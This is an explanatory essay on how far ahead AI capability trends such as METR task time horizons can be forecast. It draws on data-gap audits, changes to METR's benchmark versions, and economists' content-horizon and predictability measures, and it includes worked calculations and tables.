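Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but found that the data would not support it without strong extra assumptions. The paper instead presents an audit covering 62 AI systems up to August 12, 2026. The audit has a single author and uses a selected sample, so its percentages don't describe the whole field.

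In the sample, 43 systems have a training compute estimate and 26 have a METR measurement, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but METR has measured none of them. Of the 27 closed models, 19 have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Whitfill and colleagues explain the steady trend by proposing that task time horizons depend on compute, but these gaps make that explanation very hard to check from public data on leading models. The gaps also depend on what companies choose to disclose, so they aren't random.

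The audit also contains 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results. Of these, 52 (73.2%) come from METR's program and rely on the same collection of tasks and the same curve-fitting method, so they aren't independent confirmations of a trend.

Costa then looked at what happens when a test changes. METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1 in January 2026, and seven systems in the audit have results on both. Costa fitted the line

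log₂(new) = α + β · log₂(old)

where "old" and "new" are a model's task time horizons on the two versions. If β is 1, the new version multiplies every estimate by the same amount and the growth rate doesn't change. Costa found a β of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version then corresponds to growth by a factor of 2.3 on the new one, and a tenfold increase to a 16-fold one (our calculation).

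METR's new version of its task set changed the slope of the trend, which is some evidence against the argument that shared measurement errors leave the slope unchanged. METR (2026) reports that its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and it thinks the new set probably has a slightly different spread of difficulty.

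The length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete would have to double about five times to reach a month. By our calculation, that would take about 28 months at the rate measured with the old version of the test and 21 months at the rate measured with the new one, so the change of test shortened the forecast by about seven months.

Carrying a result from one benchmark to another is harder still, because the result can depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 1.312 using percentages, 1.984 using the logarithms of the scores, and 0.976 (interval 0.793 to 1.159) on a logit scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. A similar scale, probit, gave 1.043.

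The choice of scale matters because it changes the relative size of gains. A rise from 80% to 90% is twice as large as a rise from 90% to 95% in percentage points, but the two are about equal on a logit scale because both cut the errors in half. Logit and probit scales suit scores that can't exceed 100%, but Costa points out that this alone doesn't make either of them correct. Depending on the scale, an analyst could find that progress carries over to MMLU-Pro almost unchanged or that it looks about 31% faster there.

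Testing more systems on both versions would make changes in slope easier to detect. With six or seven systems, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it is about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change would require 31 shared systems for the two METR versions and 23 for the two MMLU tests. These estimates assume the same noise and spread of scores as in the existing comparisons. A sample chosen to cover a wider range of ability could need a different number.

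### A stretch where difficulty barely rises

Even within a single version, METR's scale may be uneven. METR assumes that each doubling of the time people need for a task makes the task harder for an AI system by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks.

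They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can bend where the data require. They fitted it in two ways. The more elaborate way uses an item-response model, a tool from educational testing that estimates abilities and difficulties together, much as Ho and colleagues did for benchmarks. This model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It also accounts for how an AI system's repeated attempts at a task tend to turn out alike. All the attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

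Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on groups of tasks held out from the fitting. Both predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The improvement came mainly from systems with task time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems it was too uncertain to count as evidence.

The fitted curve rises fairly steadily except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. In METR's suite, a half-hour task is on average only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

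An uneven scale like this can mislead anyone who extends a straight line. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that ability grows steadily and normally doubles the task time horizon three times a year. Going from 2 minutes to 30 takes almost four doublings, or about 16 months. If difficulty rises with task length only a third as fast as usual between 2 and 30 minutes, models cover that range in about five months. A forecaster who measured the time horizons correctly and fitted a line to those five months would expect growth three times too fast afterward. Forecasters would also overestimate progress just before a range where difficulty rises unusually fast, and underestimate it just before another where difficulty rises slowly.

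Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's chart mean equal gains in ability, though they do not dispute the exponential growth it shows.

### How much the breaks matter

The flat stretch affects METR's published trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's estimated ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's task time horizons (R² = 0.996). By assuming a straight line, METR seems to have averaged over the flat stretch and ended up measuring general ability on its tasks, which has grown steadily.

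That preserves the trend but makes its units more doubtful. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 has a task time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability directly, that one update would be a bigger advance than all previous AI progress.

The change of version looks less serious over a longer period. From 2019 onward, METR's doubling time is 196 days on both versions, although the comparison reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models. METR also analyzed the same results in many other ways, and most of the alternative estimates stayed inside the existing, very wide confidence intervals. Other reasonable curves lowered recent estimates by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. METR regards the choice of tasks as a larger source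 of uncertainty.

Removing the public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's task time horizon by 40%. Even that would push a forecast date back by only about three months at a doubling time of 131 days (our calculation). Costa, too, accepts that a forecast based on release dates can be useful even when compute figures are missing.

None of this supplies data on longer tasks. METR's suite has no task over 30 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has human timings for only 5 and estimated the rest. Between 30 hours and a working month of 167 hours, difficulty could rise slowly or steeply, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it will follow the earlier trend. METR adds that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A forecaster who extends the trend to month-long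 tasks could be right about how fast ability grows and still get the date badly wrong.

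## How economists measure how far ahead a forecast is informative

A trend in AI capability might stay informative for six months or for six years. Economists know how to calculate how long their own forecasts stay informative. They need a record of past forecasts, the outcomes, and a naive forecast to compare them with.

### Forecast content and the content horizon

In 1999 Galbraith, in *Content Horizons for Forecasts of Economic Time Series*, defined forecast content at lead time h as

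C(h) = 1 − MSE(model, h) / MSE(mean, h)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared forecast errors. The numerator is the MSE of the model's forecasts, and the denominator is the MSE from using the long-run average (the unconditional mean) as the forecast.

A perfect forecast has a content of 1, one only as accurate as the average has a content of 0, and a less accurate one has negative content. Because the errors are squared, content can make a forecast seem better than it is. If a model typically misses growth by 0.4 percentage points and the average misses by 0.5, the model's errors are only 20% smaller, but its content is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 36%.

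C(h) often stays just above zero, too low to be useful, over many horizons before reaching zero at the content horizon. Galbraith and Tkacz therefore also report the horizons at which content falls below 10%, 5% and 2%.

All this assumes that the series has a stable average, which most AI scores lack. GDP lacks one too, so economists forecast its growth rate instead.

### Earlier and broader versions

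In *How far can we forecast?* (2018), Breitung and Knüppel trace the idea to Henri Theil, who in 1958 proposed dividing a forecaster's typical error (the square root of the MSE) by that of a naive forecast, usually "no change". A ratio close to 1 means the forecaster has added almost nothing. If both measures use the same naive forecast, content is 1 minus the square of Theil's ratio. In 1976, Charles Nelson replaced "no change" with the average, which turns the measure into an R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explain. Emanuel Parzen used the same comparison in 1981 to ask how far ahead a model can forecast. Galbraith's version also accounts for errors in estimating the forecasting model.

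Diebold and Kilian, in *Measuring Predictability*, avoid the need for a stable average by comparing a short lead time j with a longer one, k:

P(j, k) = 1 − (expected loss at j) / (expected loss at k)

"Loss" can be the squared error or any other penalty that grows with the size of the error. A forecaster more concerned about underestimates can penalize them more heavily than overestimates.

Their measure can be computed even for a random walk, a series whose next change doesn't depend on its past. Squared errors grow in proportion to the lead time, so P = 1 − j/k. If k is 40 quarters, P is 0.975 at one quarter and 0.5 at twenty. But nobody can beat a "no change" forecast of a random walk, so by Theil's measure the same series is completely unpredictable. A high P means only that near forecasts are much better than distant ones. P also depends on the choice of k. Doubling k to 80 quarters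 raises P at twenty quarters from 0.5 to 0.75, although the forecast is the same.

Diebold and Kilian applied the measure to US investment from 1947 to 1994, with k set at 40 quarters. Predictability was close to 80% one quarter ahead, 20% a year ahead and about zero beyond two years. Among the components of investment, changes in business inventories were almost unpredictable beyond a year, while spending on buildings and other structures was still more than 20% predictable five years ahead. Many of the estimates had wide confidence intervals.

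### A worked example

The simplest useful forecasting model is a first-order autoregression:

Yₜ − μ = φ(Yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

Here μ is the long-run average, φ is the share of any deviation from it that carries over into the next period, and ε is an unpredictable shock. Breitung and Knüppel estimated φ at 0.42 for quarterly US GDP growth between 1996 and 2016. Their estimates imply an average of about 0.57% a quarter. After a strong quarter of 1.5%, the model would forecast growth of 0.96%, 0.73% and 0.64% for the next three quarters (our calculation). By the third quarter, the forecast is almost the same as the average.

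The content of these forecasts follows from the shocks that have yet to happen. Let σ² be the variance of one shock. A forecast h periods ahead misses h shocks, and the earlier ones have partly faded by the time the outcome arrives. Its mean squared error is

σ²(1 + φ² + φ⁴ + … + φ²ʰ⁻²) = σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²)

The long-run average misses all the shocks, old and new, so its mean squared error is the full variance of the series, σ²/(1 − φ²). Dividing the first by the second gives 1 − φ²ʰ, and therefore

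C(h) = φ²ʰ

With φ at 0.42, content is 0.18 one quarter ahead, 0.03 two quarters ahead and 0.005 three quarters ahead. Even a content of 0.18, which means an 18% cut in mean squared error, makes the typical miss only 9% smaller. A more persistent series is much easier to forecast. With φ at 0.9, content starts at 0.81 and stays above 0.05 for 14 quarters.

The formula never reaches zero, so a forecaster who knew φ exactly would have an infinite content horizon. In that case, the horizon is only meaningful if it is defined as the point where forecast content falls to some small level above zero.

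### What it costs to estimate the model

Real forecasters have to estimate φ from past data, and any error in the estimate adds to the error in the forecast. Galbraith and Tkacz give a general formula for this. For a first-order autoregression whose average is known, it simplifies to

C(h) ≈ φ²ʰ − h²φ²ʰ⁻²(1 − φ²)/T

where T is the number of periods of data (our simplification). The first term is the content with φ known, and the second is the cost of estimating it. The first term shrinks steadily as the lead time grows. Because of the h², the cost shrinks more slowly, and when φ is high it even rises at first. The two terms cancel at h = φ√(T/(1 − φ²)), and beyond that point the model does more harm than good.

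| φ | Data used to estimate it | Content above 5% until | Content above zero until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | none needed (φ known) | 1 quarter | no limit |
| 0.42 | 79 quarters | 1 quarter | 4 quarters |
| 0.42 | 20 quarters | 1 quarter | 2 quarters |
| 0.9 | none needed (φ known) | 14 quarters | no limit |
| 0.9 | 79 quarters | 11 quarters | 18 quarters |
| 0.9 | 20 quarters | 7 quarters | 9 quarters |

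These are our calculations, and the approximation is roughest with only 20 quarters of data. They still show that a forecaster can do worse with exactly the right kind of model than by forecasting the average, because there are too few data to estimate the model precisely.

Breitung and Knüppel's simulations gave an even less favorable result. They generated artificial data with φ at 0.42, estimated the model on at least 100 quarters, and made 50 forecasts at each lead time. The model's mean squared error was 12% below that of the average at one quarter, but 3% above it at two and 6% above it at three. This is partly because they calculated the average from the same period they were forecasting. No forecaster could have known that average at the time, and it is harder to beat than the average of past data. Slightly negative content therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster should have used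 the average instead.

### Testing whether content is real

A model can beat the average by luck when the record is short. Until 2018, economists had no formal test for this and judged how far ahead forecasts were informative from the estimates alone. Breitung and Knüppel test the null hypothesis that the forecast's mean squared error at a given lead time is at least as large as the variance of the outcome. If the data allow a researcher to reject this hypothesis, the forecast is informative at that lead time.

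Economists routinely compare two forecasts with a test that Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. The researcher subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's at each date, averages the differences, and divides by the standard error of that average. If the result is far enough from zero when compared with a standard normal distribution, the researcher concludes that one forecast is better.

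The ordinary test fails when one of the forecasts is the average, because most models contain the average as a special case. An autoregression with φ at zero, for example, always predicts the average. If the future really is unpredictable, a well-estimated model's forecasts will be nearly identical to the average, with tiny differences due to estimation error. Breitung and Knüppel prove that the test statistic then behaves like half the absolute value of a normal variable, so it is almost never negative. But a researcher using the ordinary test needs a value below about −1.6 to conclude that the model is better.

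The ordinary test therefore rarely raises false alarms, but it also usually misses real information. In simulations with a true content of 0.07, it detected the information only 12% of the time with 50 forecasts and 20% of the time with 100.

One remedy is to keep the statistic and compare it with the correct distribution. This is much better at detecting informative forecasts, but too many uninformative forecasts pass in samples of realistic size. With 200 periods for estimation and 50 forecasts, about 11% pass instead of the intended 5%.

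Breitung and Knüppel's other remedy is a regression of the outcomes on the forecasts:

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × forecast + error

If the forecasts contain no information, outcomes are no higher on average after high forecasts than after low ones, and the slope β₁ is zero. The researcher tests whether the slope is greater than zero. The test is one-sided because a negative slope, which means outcomes tended to be low when forecasts were high, isn't evidence of a useful forecast. The standard errors also have to account for overlap between the forecast periods. Year-ahead forecasts made in January and April will both miss a shock that happens in the autumn, so their errors aren't independent.

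The slope test is conservative. With the same 200 periods and 50 forecasts, uninformative forecasts pass it only 2.4% of the time. When the simulated forecasts had a content of 0.07, the test detected it 61% of the time with 50 forecasts and 81% with 100.

However, the slope test ignores bias. Forecasts that are always two points too high can still have a slope of 1, even if their mean squared error is far worse than that of the average. Someone who noticed the bias could correct it by subtracting two points, but anyone who took the published figures at face value would have been better off using the average.

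To estimate the content horizon, the researcher tests each lead time in turn, starting with the shortest, and stops at the first one where the test cannot reject the null hypothesis. The estimate is the lead time just before that one. Both tests need only the forecasts and the outcomes, so they work on expert surveys even when the experts' methods are unknown.

### How many forecasts a test needs

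A test's power is its chance of detecting information that exists. Breitung and Knüppel show that both of their tests have at least 93% power when n × R² is 10 or more, where n is the number of forecasts and R² is the share of variation they explain. R² equals forecast content when the forecasts make the best use of their information.

In the GDP example, we calculate from the rule that detecting the content of 0.18 at one quarter takes about 57 forecasts, or 14 years of quarterly data. Detecting the content of 0.03 at two quarters takes about 320 forecasts, or 80 years, and detecting the content of 0.005 at three quarters takes more than 450 years. These figures are optimistic, because the rule comes from a simple case with forecasts one period ahead, independent errors and plenty of data for estimating the model.

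Breitung and Knüppel simulated GDP data with realistic sample sizes. In these simulations, forecasts are truly informative at every lead time, though soon only very slightly. With 100 forecasts, the slope test put the horizon at one quarter in 66% of simulations and at two quarters in 28%. With 50 forecasts, it found no informative lead time in 12% of simulations. A short estimated horizon can therefore mean either that the information runs out quickly or that there are too few forecasts to detect it further ahead.

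According to the formula behind the rule, a record of ten forecasts would need to explain about half the variation in outcomes to reach the same power, but the formula is unreliable with so few forecasts.

### How far ahead economic forecasts are informative

Galbraith and Tkacz estimated horizons for nine Canadian and ten US series, with data from 1969 to 2004. They tried autoregressions, factor models (which summarize as many as 229 other economic series in a few common factors), and combinations of the two. They backtested each method, starting with a model estimated on the first half of the data. The table gives the results for the best method on some of the series.

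| Series | Content above 5% until |
|---|---|
| US disposable income, monthly growth | less than 1 month |
| US industrial production, monthly growth | 1 month |
| US and Canadian GDP, quarterly growth | 1 quarter |
| Canadian government surplus or deficit | 7 quarters |
| Canadian current account | 14 quarters |
| US government surplus or deficit | at least 16 quarters |
| US and Canadian inflation | at least 36 months |

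The horizons range from less than a month to more than three years. Picking the best method after seeing the results probably makes them look slightly longer, although they were fairly similar across methods. The choice of minimum forecast content can matter more. For the US three-month interest rate after inflation, the best method's content stayed above 10% for 4 months and above 5% for 28 months.

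Galbraith and Tkacz then used about 80 published studies to see how far ahead economists forecast. The median study of US GDP went out to 8 quarters and the longest to 40, but the content horizon was one or two quarters. For US industrial production, the median was 36 months and the content horizon was one month. They don't regard the long forecasts as mistakes in themselves, because people sometimes need a figure for a distant date whether or not anyone can predict it. Beyond the content horizon, though, the best available figure is the long-run average, and they suggest that forecasters say so.

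Breitung and Knüppel tested professional forecasts instead of building their own. The company Consensus Economics surveys economists at research institutes and other organizations every quarter, and it is hard to forecast more accurately than the average of their answers. The tests covered forecasts up to six quarters ahead for the G7 countries and the euro area, with up to 79 quarters of data from 1996 to 2016. The table shows the median horizon across countries in quarters, with the current quarter counted as zero.

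| Forecast | Corrected Diebold–Mariano test | Slope test |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, growth on previous quarter | 1.5 | 2 |
| Consumer prices, growth on a year earlier | 3 | 3 |
| Private consumption, growth on previous quarter | 0.5 | 3 |
| Three-month interest rate, quarterly change | 2 | 2 |

Results for single countries are much less stable. The corrected Diebold–Mariano test gives Italy's GDP forecasts a horizon of one quarter, while the slope test gives five. For private consumption, the two tests give different horizons even at the median, perhaps because consumption forecasts are often biased and only the Diebold–Mariano test penalizes bias. In Japan and the United Kingdom, the corrected test did not show that consumption forecasts were informative even for the current quarter.

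The forecasters seem to know roughly how far ahead their information is useful. In 2016, their longer-range forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the 2.27% average over the period studied.

### Why two horizons may not be comparable

Inflation has a longer forecast horizon than GDP in the table, three quarters against two, but *The trouble with predictions* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) explains why this does not mean inflation is easier to forecast. The GDP figures measure growth over one quarter, while the inflation figures measure growth over a year, which is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates. In a forecast of this quarter's annual inflation, three of those four rates are already known.

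Even if quarterly rates were completely unpredictable, a forecaster could predict part of annual inflation by adding up the known rates and using the long-run average for the unknown ones. By our calculation, this annual forecast would have a content of 0.75 for the current quarter, 0.5 for the next, 0.25 for the one after and zero at three quarters ahead. So a horizon of three quarters for annual inflation means that forecasters could predict the quarterly rate only for the quarter they were already in. On a like-for-like basis, GDP may be slightly easier to forecast than inflation.

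The same thing would happen with any measure of change over a long window, including the yearly gain in an AI score that researchers update every month. A horizon therefore depends on how the data are expressed. Inflation had one of the longest horizons in Galbraith and Tkacz's results, but it would have had a very short one if they had forecast changes in the inflation rate instead of the rate itself.

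A shift in a series' average can also artificially lengthen the horizon. Suppose a country's inflation averages 8% for twenty years and 2% for the next twenty, with a standard deviation of one point in each period. Forecasting the forty-year average of 5% every year would give a mean squared error of 10. A forecaster who noticed which period they were in, and forecast that period's average, would have a mean squared error of 1 and a content of 90% at any lead time that didn't cross the break. Yet they couldn't predict the ups and downs within either period, or the break itself. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that this effect may have lengthened their horizons for inflation in particular.

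Horizons also depend on the forecasting method and on what the forecaster knows. When Breitung and Knüppel included periods with large increases in Japan's sales tax, forecasts of Japanese inflation became informative at all six quarters they tested. The government had announced the increases well in advance, so forecasters knew of a coming jump in prices that no model of past inflation could have predicted. Without such information, a short horizon shows the limits of one method, and a better method might extend it. Galbraith and Tkacz make this point about their own estimates, which they offer as benchmarks for others to beat.

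Central banks publish forecasts far beyond the estimated horizons. Those in the euro area have published projections up to three years ahead since 2016. Breitung and Knüppel conclude that forecasts of growth and inflation for the third calendar year can't be informative, because such forecasts would require useful forecasts of quarterly rates at least six quarters ahead. They still see some value in the projections as scenarios that show how the economy might respond to a given path of interest rates. They also acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect weak information at long lead times.

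### The forecastability profile

A recent approach removes the forecasting method from the definition altogether. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, measures how much any method could possibly gain from a given set of information. The forecasts are probabilities rather than single numbers, and the penalty is the logarithmic loss, −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Forecastability at lead time h is

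F(h) = H(outcome) − H(outcome | information)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is a forecaster's uncertainty about the outcome when they know only how often each value occurs in the long run. The second is the uncertainty that remains after they make perfect use of the information. The difference, called mutual information, equals the largest reduction in expected loss that any method can achieve. Catt credits this result to the climate scientist Timothy DelSole, who established it in 2004. Plotting F(h) against lead time gives the forecastability profile.

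When the outcomes and the information follow normal distributions, the profile is forecast content on another scale:

F(h) = −½ ln(1 − R²)

where R² is the content of the best possible forecast. For the GDP example with φ known, F is about 0.097 at one quarter, 0.016 at two and 0.003 at three (our calculation). In other words, the best forecast gives the actual outcome about 10% more probability than the long-run distribution does at one quarter, but only 1.6% more at two and 0.3% more at three. When the distributions aren't normal, the profile can pick up patterns that R² misses, such as a series that is more variable after some values than others.

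The profile separates two possible reasons for a poor forecast. The method may be wasting information that a better model could use, or the information may be missing from the data. A more complex model won't help if the information is missing, so the forecaster needs new data.

Catt (2026), in *On the Limits of Prediction*, also argues against reducing the profile to a single horizon. In one example, a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern is predictable 1 to 4 months ahead and again 11 to 13 months ahead, but not in between. A researcher who tested each lead time in turn and stopped at the first failure, month 5, would miss the predictability at 11 to 13 months. Catt recommends listing every lead time at which forecastability exceeds a chosen threshold.

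This warning is valid only for forecasters who leave out some of the past data. In Catt's worked version of the seasonal example, the forecaster uses only the latest month's figure. Someone with the full history would also have last year's figures for the months in between. For a series whose behavior doesn't change over time, a forecast based on the whole past can't become more informative as the lead time grows, because the forecaster would be working with strictly older data. Breitung and Knüppel's rule of stopping at the first failure relies on this.

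Catt recommends estimating a profile from at least 200 observations, which is almost 17 years of monthly figures. If the series later starts to behave differently, the profile may no longer describe it, and estimating a new one can take a long run of new data.

So far the profile has been only a weak guide to forecast accuracy. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, estimated profiles for 47,992 monthly series from a forecasting competition, then checked them against forecasts up to 18 months ahead. The rank correlation between estimated forecastability and accuracy was 0.11 for a standard statistical method and 0.13 for a neural network, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in rank. Some of this weakness is due to chance, because Catt judged each series on a single outcome at each lead time. The pattern was much clearer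 in large groups, where the neural network's median error was 37% lower for the most forecastable tenth of the series than for the least forecastable tenth. Autocorrelation, a far simpler measure of how closely a series follows its own past, predicted accuracy almost as well. A low estimate doesn't show that a series is unpredictable, because Catt compared each outcome with only one earlier value.

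## Which naive forecast an AI forecast should have to beat

The long-run average, which economists use as their naive forecast, is too easy to beat in AI, where scores mostly rise. People who disagree about how long AI trends stay informative partly disagree about which naive forecast to use instead.

For a series without a fixed average, Breitung and Knüppel suggest "no change" as the naive forecast. They apply their tests to the growth of such a series, which makes average growth the naive forecast. A third candidate in AI is that growth will soon level off.

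Naive forecasts can give very different answers. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee looks back at a forecast from January 14, 2026. The longest task time horizon METR had measured by then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, but at the pace since 2019, leading models would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster suspected that progress had sped up and guessed 24 hours, with a 60% range of 15 to 40.

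Two weeks later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table applies each to the same starting point (our calculations).

| Naive forecast made in January 2026 | Task time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| No change | 5 hours |
| Average growth since 2019 | 17 hours |
| Average growth since 2023 | 32 hours |
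| Average growth since 2024 | 77 hours |

In February, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and the forecaster raised the guess for December to more than 100 hours. But METR's tasks can't show which growth rate came closest, because all three growth forecasts are above the 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

### What beating each one would prove

A forecaster who beats a "no change" forecast has shown that they knew AI would improve, and roughly by how much. That knowledge is useful to a developer who schedules tests on the assumption that little will change between them. But beating "no change" is a low bar for anyone choosing between 2027 and 2029 as the date of some milestone, because both dates already imply rapid growth.

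Average growth is harder to beat. Ho and colleagues call their straight-line projection a "naive forecast", so their baseline is the very method that supporters of extrapolation want to test. Someone who says that AI progress has accelerated should be able to beat that projection. The strict test is therefore whether the recent pace predicts the future pace better than the long-run average does.

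Saturation is a poor naive forecast for METR's measure, because the forecaster has to estimate where the ceiling is. Ge and colleagues report that their single S-curve fits METR's 15 leading models with a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve, which means typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't like for like. They fitted their curve to minimize misses in minutes, whereas METR minimized misses on a logarithmic scale. For example, a curve that gave GPT-2 a task time horizon of one minute instead of two seconds would be off by less than a minute, but by nearly five doublings. Both figures also measure error on the results used to fit the curves, so neither is a forecast error.

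Benchmarks scored in percentages have a known maximum. A simple naive forecast for them assumes that the odds of a right answer keep growing at their past rate. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Extending that rise in a straight line for two more years gives an impossible 105%, while constant growth in the odds gives 94.5% (our calculation). Even that is too high if faulty tasks limit legitimate scores to about 84%. Once a benchmark is saturated, a forecast of "no change" is almost perfect, so forecast content measured against it falls to zero even if AI is still improving quickly.

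### When growth is steady

Random ups and downs never make a trend useless if the underlying growth rate is constant.

The error formula comes from Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, who credit an earlier version to Sampson (1991). They studied the logarithm of a technology's cost, but the same model works for the logarithm of a task time horizon, y:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

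Each period adds steady growth μ and a random shock n with standard deviation σ. The shocks are permanent, so a lucky breakthrough raises every later value.

A forecaster estimates μ as the average growth over the last m periods and extends it h periods from the latest value. The forecast misses h new shocks, which have a combined variance of σ²h. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, with a variance of σ²/m. Repeating that mistake for h periods multiplies its variance by h². So the two mean squared errors are

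trend: σ²(h + h²/m)

no change: σ²h + μ²h²

Both include σ²h, because neither forecaster can foresee the shocks. What remains is σ²/m for the trend and μ² for "no change", each multiplied by h². The trend therefore wins if

(μ/σ)² > 1/m

The lead time h cancels, so a trend forecast that beats "no change" one quarter ahead also beats it ten years ahead. Noise alone therefore never produces a finite content horizon.

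The amount of history needed varies widely between technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data. The cost of transistors fell by 0.50 a year on a natural logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.24. That makes (μ/σ)² about 4.3, so a single year of data would be enough. For aluminum, the figures were 0.02 and 0.08, and a forecaster would need more than about 16 years of data (our calculations).

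Content even rises with lead time. Dividing one error by the other gives

C(h) = h(μ² − σ²/m) / (σ² + μ²h)

Solar panel prices fell by about 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 15%. With 33 years of data, the content of a trend forecast, measured against "no change", is 0.29 one year ahead and 0.76 ten years ahead (our calculation). In a single year, a shock can easily hide the price drop. Over ten years the drop is ten times as large, but the combined effect of the shocks grows only about threefold because they partly cancel out. The trend forecast still gets less accurate as the lead time grows, but more slowly than "no change" does.

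The choice of naive forecast also affects how to test for a content horizon. Forecasts of a rising series can become more informative relative to "no change" further ahead, so economists' rule of stopping at the first lead time that fails doesn't work. Catt's advice to check every lead time separately is sound here.

### A backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on technologies including chemicals, computer hardware, solar panels, household appliances and DNA sequencing. For each past year, they estimated the growth rate from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts.

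Errors grew with lead time almost exactly as the formula predicts, but the mean squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would have produced. Good years tended to follow good years, and the predicted errors matched the actual ones well once Farmer and Lafond assumed that 63% of each shock repeated the following year. By our rough calculation, with shocks like these a trend needs about twice as much history to beat a forecast of "no change". There was also some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years.

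The backtest includes several technologies whose costs had clear trend breaks. Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. That supports people who trust AI trends for years at a time.

The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear power. They chose these using each technology's full record, which no forecaster would have had at the time, and dropping them favors trend forecasts over forecasts of "no change". They also measured the cost of making known products. A fall in the price of polyethylene doesn't depend on anyone inventing a new ability, whereas the rise of reasoning models did.

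### When growth itself drifts

A more worrying possibility is that the growth rate wanders. Suppose it changes by a random amount each quarter, with standard deviation σ_g, and the forecaster knows today's rate exactly. A change next quarter affects all h quarters of the forecast, a change in the quarter after that affects h − 1 of them, and so on. The variance this adds is

σ_g²(h² + (h−1)² + … + 1) = σ_g² · h(h+1)(2h+1)/6

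Neither forecaster can foresee it, so it goes into both errors. The content of the trend forecast, measured against "no change", becomes

C(h) = μ²h² / (σ²h + μ²h² + σ_g² · h(h+1)(2h+1)/6)

For illustration, let μ be 0.43 doublings a quarter, which corresponds to METR's original seven-month doubling time. The values of 0.3 for σ and 0.15 for σ_g are made up.

| Lead time | Typical miss, trend (doublings) | Typical miss, "no change" (doublings) | Content | Content if growth didn't drift |
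|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 4 quarters | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 12 quarters | 4.0 | 6.5 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 40 quarters | 22.4 | 28.2 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Content rises for about a year and then falls. In the next quarter or two, random shocks hide much of the growth, but after a year enough growth has accumulated to stand out. Further ahead, content falls because the variance from drift in the growth rate increases roughly with the cube of the lead time, while the advantage of knowing the growth rate increases only with the square. Content peaks at about √3 × σ/σ_g quarters, or 3.5 with these values.

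A forecast can have a high content without being accurate if "no change" is even less accurate. Three years ahead, the trend has a content of 0.63, which would be high for a GDP forecast. But it typically misses by four doublings, a factor of 16, so it would be nearly useless for predicting when a model will reach a given capability threshold.

Content also never reaches zero in this model, and by our calculation it takes about 55 years to fall to 10%. A content horizon measured against "no change" mostly reflects how bad "no change" is as a forecast of something that doubles every few months, so the 55-year figure does not show that AI trends are informative until the 2080s.

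The model probably overstates the uncertainty at long lead times. It allows growth to turn negative, which happens about a fifth of the time after three years, but the record for the best AI system can't fall.

### The recent pace against the long-run pace

To apply the strict test, compare two forecasters who both extend a trend. One uses the average pace of the last year and the other the average pace of the last seven years. With m quarters of data, the variance of the error in estimating today's growth rate is

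σ²/m + σ_g²(m−1)(2m−1)/(6m)

The first part is noise, which shrinks with more data. The second is staleness, which grows as the forecaster uses older data from when the pace was different. The table shows the content of the one-year forecaster's predictions, with the seven-year forecaster's predictions as the naive forecast (our calculations, with σ at 0.3 as before).

| Lead time | Steady growth (σ_g = 0) | Drifting growth (σ_g = 0.15) |
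|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | −0.21 | 0.51 |
| 1 year | −0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 years | −1.80 | 0.51 |
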